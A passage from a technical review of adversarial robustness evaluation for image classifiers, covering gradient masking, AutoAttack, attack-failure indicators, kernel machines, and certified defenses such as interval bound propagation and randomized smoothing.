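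In the last two rows, SPSA lowered accuracy only half a percentage point more than PGD did, a gap easily dismissed as noise. AutoAttack lowered it by about another 30 points. Feature Scatter also passed the test with no distance limit. Doubling the allowed distance gave the clearest warning, because it hardly helped PGD against either of these networks but cut the PGD-trained network's accuracy from 29.5 to 8.0 percent.

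Failing one of these tests is therefore strong evidence of masking, but passing them all is much weaker evidence that a network is robust. A gradient-free search can also miss adversarial examples. SPSA left the network with clipped weight updates at 41 percent accuracy, although adversarial examples existed for every image.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks to reduce dependence on any single one, and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a ratio of logits. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. The fourth, Square, randomly alters square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack.

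The logit ratio is the correct class's logit minus the largest wrong-class logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 8, 5 and 2, and the first class correct, the ratio is 3/6 = 0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 50 saturates the softmax but leaves the ratio at 0.5. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the ratio either.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) shows why it is useful to attack with two losses. A network trained with defensive distillation was 99 percent accurate under the cross-entropy attack and 0 percent accurate under the ratio attack. The cross-entropy attack was stronger against a second network, which rejects suspicious images, leaving it 2 percent accurate compared with 20 percent under the ratio attack. Almost all of the second network's scores were equal, so the ratio's denominator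 was close to zero.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, flags a result as doubtful when a network's accuracy is lower under the gradient-free attack Square than under the three gradient-based attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that this check misses some flawed evaluations, because finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and takes more computation. Randomly combining several front ends like the one Boytsov and colleagues built can also defeat all four attacks.

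The four searches are slow. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* that they took 5.4 hours for 1,000 images on one large vision transformer with an H100 GPU, or about 19 seconds per image.

An attack's performance also depends on its software implementation. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarize a comparison of 102 attacks on nine networks. They scored each attack by how close it came, across all perturbation sizes, to the best result any attack achieved. On CIFAR-10, the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9 percent in one library and 26 percent in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

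### Checking the search itself

Instead of comparing attacks, Pintor and colleagues look for signs that a search has gone wrong. They define six indicators:

- The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error.
- The loss varies by 10 percent or more, on average, among random points within 0.001 of the image.
- The search found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later, harmless point.
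- The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps.
- The result fools the substitute used to compute gradients but not the real network.
- The search fails even with no distance limit.

The third fault was present in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

Pintor and colleagues re-examined seven defenses. At least one indicator fired for every original evaluation, and repairing the attacks lowered accuracy to between 0 and 9 percent. The hardest case was a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its loss change abruptly. An attack that averaged over 2,000 noisy copies of the image and took more steps cut the network's accuracy from 67 to 9 percent. Two indicators still fired, so its true accuracy under attack may be lower. No indicator fired for the properly conducted evaluations of an ordinary network and an adversarially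 trained one.

Pintor and colleagues also tested six defended networks from recent papers, and the last indicator fired for all six. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, which seems too strong. One of the six was a network adversarially trained with extra unlabeled images. When Gomes attacked a network from the same work using plain PGD with no limit, its accuracy fell to zero, so the indicator may have detected a weakness in one particular search. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation can also be unreliable when no indicator fires, since a stronger attack may still succeed.

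### A checklist that a masked network can pass

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masking in 2018. Besides the failures described above, the signs include a single gradient step doing better than many, and random sampling finding adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. They warned that the list might not cover every case, but later papers often treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense was sound.

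Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) offer parametric noise injection as a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. This method adds random noise to a network's weights and learns how strong the noise should be. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues combined it with adversarial training in a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with pixel changes of up to 4/255.

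| Network | Unaltered images | PGD | PGD, gradients averaged over 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | not needed |
| Noise in the weights | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

The noise seemed to raise accuracy under attack by almost 10 points. Averaging the gradients removed the gain and left the noisy network 6 points below the one without noise. The noisy network kept some real robustness from adversarial training.

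Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' checklist results and did not repeat the tests on their own networks, which leaves a gap in the counterexample. Still, the checklist would plausibly miss this defense, because it compares attacks with one another, and noise in the weights weakens gradient-free searches as well as gradient-based ones. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but note that even this may not catch everything.

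Plotting the loss around an image is another simple check. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found a surface full of spikes and small dips. Holding the defense's random choices constant made the surface much smoother, but a dip that could trap a gradient search remained. According to the paper, this plot and another existing test would have given strong evidence of masking before publication.

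### Masking in a kernel machine

The comparison with a gradient-free search is still catching new cases. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, used it on models that are not neural networks. A kernel machine scores an input by its similarity to each training example:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The kernel K measures similarity, and training sets the weights αᵢ. This is slow with many training examples, so a random feature classifier approximates it with a sum of waves with random frequencies.

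The table compares the two on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, using the Laplacian kernel, which decays exponentially with distance.

| Pixel change | Exact kernel, PGD | Exact kernel, SPSA | Random features, PGD | Random features, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.26% | 92.26% | 89.43% | 89.43% |
| 1/255 | 91.56% | 91.82% | 87.22% | 77.11% |
| 8/255 | 85.08% | 88.00% | 84.62% | 30.12% |
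| 20/255 | 62.61% | 76.55% | 81.08% | 8.55% |
| 40/255 | 12.49% | 42.70% | 71.15% | 8.07% |

At 8/255, the two models have almost the same accuracy under PGD, but the random feature classifier loses most of its apparent robustness under SPSA. PGD is the stronger attack throughout against the exact kernel, so the masking seems to come from the approximation rather than the kernel.

Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to this kernel's frequencies, which come from a distribution that produces some extremely large values. Very high-frequency waves create ripples, which affect SPSA less because it compares values a short distance apart. They found no masking with the Gaussian kernel, whose frequencies are rarely so extreme.

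They also conclude that their other models do not mask gradients, because SPSA did worse than PGD on them. The evidence for this is weaker, because their SPSA used only 16 or 32 random directions per step on images with 784 pixels. On the exact kernel at 40/255, SPSA left accuracy 30 points higher than PGD did, so a model whose PGD accuracy was 20 points too high could have passed the same test.

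### A robustness score from a single gradient

Wang and colleagues propose ranking models without attacking them. For each of about ten images, they compute the loss gradient once and keep only the signs of its components. They then measure how well the edges in this sign map match the edges in the image. They hypothesize that robust models are sensitive along the shapes in an image, while fragile ones are sensitive in scattered places.

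The score was tested on 38 models, including some that answer questions about images. It ordered 83.7 percent of pairs of models the same way as a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 74.3 percent for the best earlier method and about half for guessing. Ranking 14 classifiers took 18 seconds. Shuffling the positions of the gradient's components reduced agreement to 62.1 percent, so the spatial pattern contains much of the information.

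A network could satisfy this score superficially, because the score depends on the gradient only at the images themselves. A softmax shift would not help, since it leaves the loss gradient unchanged, but a ripple would. For a two-class classifier of 8-bit images, take every pixel value xⱼ and add to one logit

a [sin((m + π)xⱼ) − sin(πxⱼ)], with m = 2π × 6 × 255 ≈ 9,613

The two sines are equal at every value an 8-bit pixel can have, so no prediction on such an image changes, and every 8-bit adversarial example for the original classifier would still work. The slope they add at these values is am cos(πxⱼ), which is positive for dark pixels and negative for bright ones. With a = 0.0001, it reaches about 0.96. Where its magnitude exceeds that of the original slope, the signs of the gradient outline the bright and dark areas of the image, which raises the score.

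This construction requires a deliberate edit, so it doesn't show whether training a network to raise the score would have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues studied only models that others had already trained, but they suggest that raising the score may also improve robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues provide some support for this, since they found that training a network to concentrate its gradients on image edges made it considerably more robust.

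Wang and colleagues present the score as a first screening before proper attacks, which is a reasonable use. Using it as a training target or as the only test in a competition would be risky, because developers would then have a reason to satisfy it superficially.

### What the path of a search can show

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) examines whether the path PGD takes reveals how robust a network is. Durgule trained three small networks on Fashion-MNIST, one normally and two with 20-step PGD at perturbation sizes of 0.1 and 0.2, and recorded the loss and the angle between successive gradients along each path.

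The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves under attacks at 0.1, with final values of 0.39 and 0.44. One would expect this, since their accuracies under those attacks were also similar, at 72.98 and 75.26 percent. Under attacks at 0.2, their accuracies were 8.35 and 68.24 percent. Durgule concludes that networks with similar curves can differ greatly in robustness, but the comparison does not support this because the curves and the differing accuracies came from attacks of different sizes.

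The gradient angles are better evidence. At the first step, the cosine between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, even though their accuracies at 0.1 were nearly equal. A network can therefore withstand PGD without steady gradients. But a low cosine can be a sign of masking, and Durgule did not run a gradient-free attack, so some of the second network's apparent robustness might be false.

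### Training on more than one point

Training methods differ in where they limit the network's response.

| Method | What training limits | Where the limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm penalty | The slope | At the training example |
| Curvature penalty | The change in slope between two points | At the pair of points chosen |
| Local-linearity penalty | The error of the linear approximation | At the worst point a search finds |
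| Multi-step adversarial training | The loss | At the worst point a search finds |
| Interval bound propagation | An upper bound on the loss | Everywhere within ε of the example |
| Randomized smoothing | The slope of an averaged classifier | Everywhere |

The first four sample the network's behavior, and only the last two bound it over a region.

### Curvature and local-linearity penalties

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues train networks with a penalty on their two-point measure of curvature. Gomes tested a network trained this way, which had 33.5 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 77.5 percent on unaltered images. Both accuracies were higher than those of the PGD-trained network and the network trained with a penalty on the logit gradients, and it showed no signs of masking. However, it came from a published paper and may have been trained better in other respects.

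Comparing two points doesn't check the rest of the neighborhood. Qin and colleagues' local-linearity penalty covers more of it by searching for the largest error in the linear approximation of the loss. That error and the slope together limit how much the loss can change.

If the loss is the sine staircase and moves of up to 0.5 from an integer are allowed, the largest error is 0.5. The error is zero for the straight line, so this penalty favors the line, whereas a gradient penalty favors the staircase. In a deep network, the search finds a large error but not necessarily the largest, so the penalty can miss a narrow steep region. Each search step also requires computing another gradient.

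Another approach is to use a model with a built-in limit on its curvature. Yadav and colleagues trained kernel machines with a Gaussian kernel and a penalty on the input gradient. Such a model's curvature in any direction is at most √3B/σ², where σ is the kernel's length scale and B is the function's norm, which a standard regularizer keeps small. If the slope is small at the data points, it can therefore grow only gradually as the input moves away from them.

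On KMNIST, Yadav and colleagues' kernel machine was 88.4 percent accurate on unaltered images and 82.4 percent under PGD at 20/255. SPSA was a weaker attack than PGD at every perturbation size. An ordinary small convolutional network fell from 95.5 to 57.6 percent under the same PGD attack, so the kernel machine was more robust but about 7 points less accurate on unaltered images. Yadav and colleagues consider kernel machines competitive only on simpler datasets.

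### Multi-step adversarial training

Multi-step adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because PGD may fail to find the worst perturbation and the network may learn to cause that failure, as in some TRADES runs. It also does nothing to limit the loss beyond the training distance, where accuracy can drop abruptly. The network that Durgule trained at 0.1 fell from 73 percent accuracy at that distance to 8 percent at twice the distance.

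Training at 0.1 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.6 to 86.0 percent, and training at 0.2 lowered it to 84.4 percent. Each batch also needed 22 forward and backward passes, 20 for the attack and two for the combined loss on original and altered images. Ordinary training needs one, and a gradient-norm penalty needs about two.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation replaces the search with arithmetic. It starts with the range of values each input may take and computes a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. Suppose the input is (1, 2), each feature may change by 0.1, and a layer has two units:

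h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1)

The range of a weighted sum is centered on its value at the original input and extends on either side by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights. Before the ReLU, the first unit therefore lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and the second between −0.2 and 0.2. The ReLU leaves the first range unchanged and cuts the second to between 0 and 0.2.

The next layer computes the score z = h₁ − h₂, and a positive score means class A. The score is at least 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55, so no allowed change can alter the answer. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss at this worst-case score, which is 0.46 here, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.31. Steep regions between data points raise this loss wherever they lie, and masked gradients cannot hide them because the method never uses the input gradient.

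The bound is often loose. In the example, the true lowest score is 0.75, which is above the bound because h₁ is smallest and h₂ largest at different inputs, while the method combines the two extremes as if they occurred together. The method can guarantee the answer only for changes of up to 0.22 per feature, although the answer holds up to 0.4. This looseness builds up from layer to layer. To keep the bound useful, training has to make the network less sensitive than the data require, which usually lowers accuracy.

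This takes little computation, since each layer handles two numbers per unit instead of one and there is no search. A guarantee for a training image does not apply to a new image, but one can compute a bound for each new image.

The intervals can also cover only the features that people have marked as irrelevant, as in the experiments of Heo et al. and Ghitu et al.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which Finlay and Oberman used to check their penalized networks, takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability p above one half, then, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019, no perturbation shorter than

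R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and R is a Euclidean length. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. The guarantee holds however jagged the original network is, because averaging over noise limits the slope of the result at every input.

The original network may still have adversarial examples very close to each image. The probability p must also be estimated by sampling. If the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies of an image, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9 percent confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Each guaranteed prediction then requires 100,000 forward passes. More noise extends the radius but lowers accuracy, because the images become harder to classify.

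Euclidean guarantees also cover much smaller changes than other tests allow. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 color image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 12, so a radius of 0.58 covers uniform changes of only about 0.4/255.

The gap is even wider for a saliency penalty's goal. Replacing a black 20-by-20-pixel hospital tag with a white one is a change of length 20. Interval bounds can cover this case by letting only the tag's pixels vary over their full range, but such wide ranges loosen the bound.
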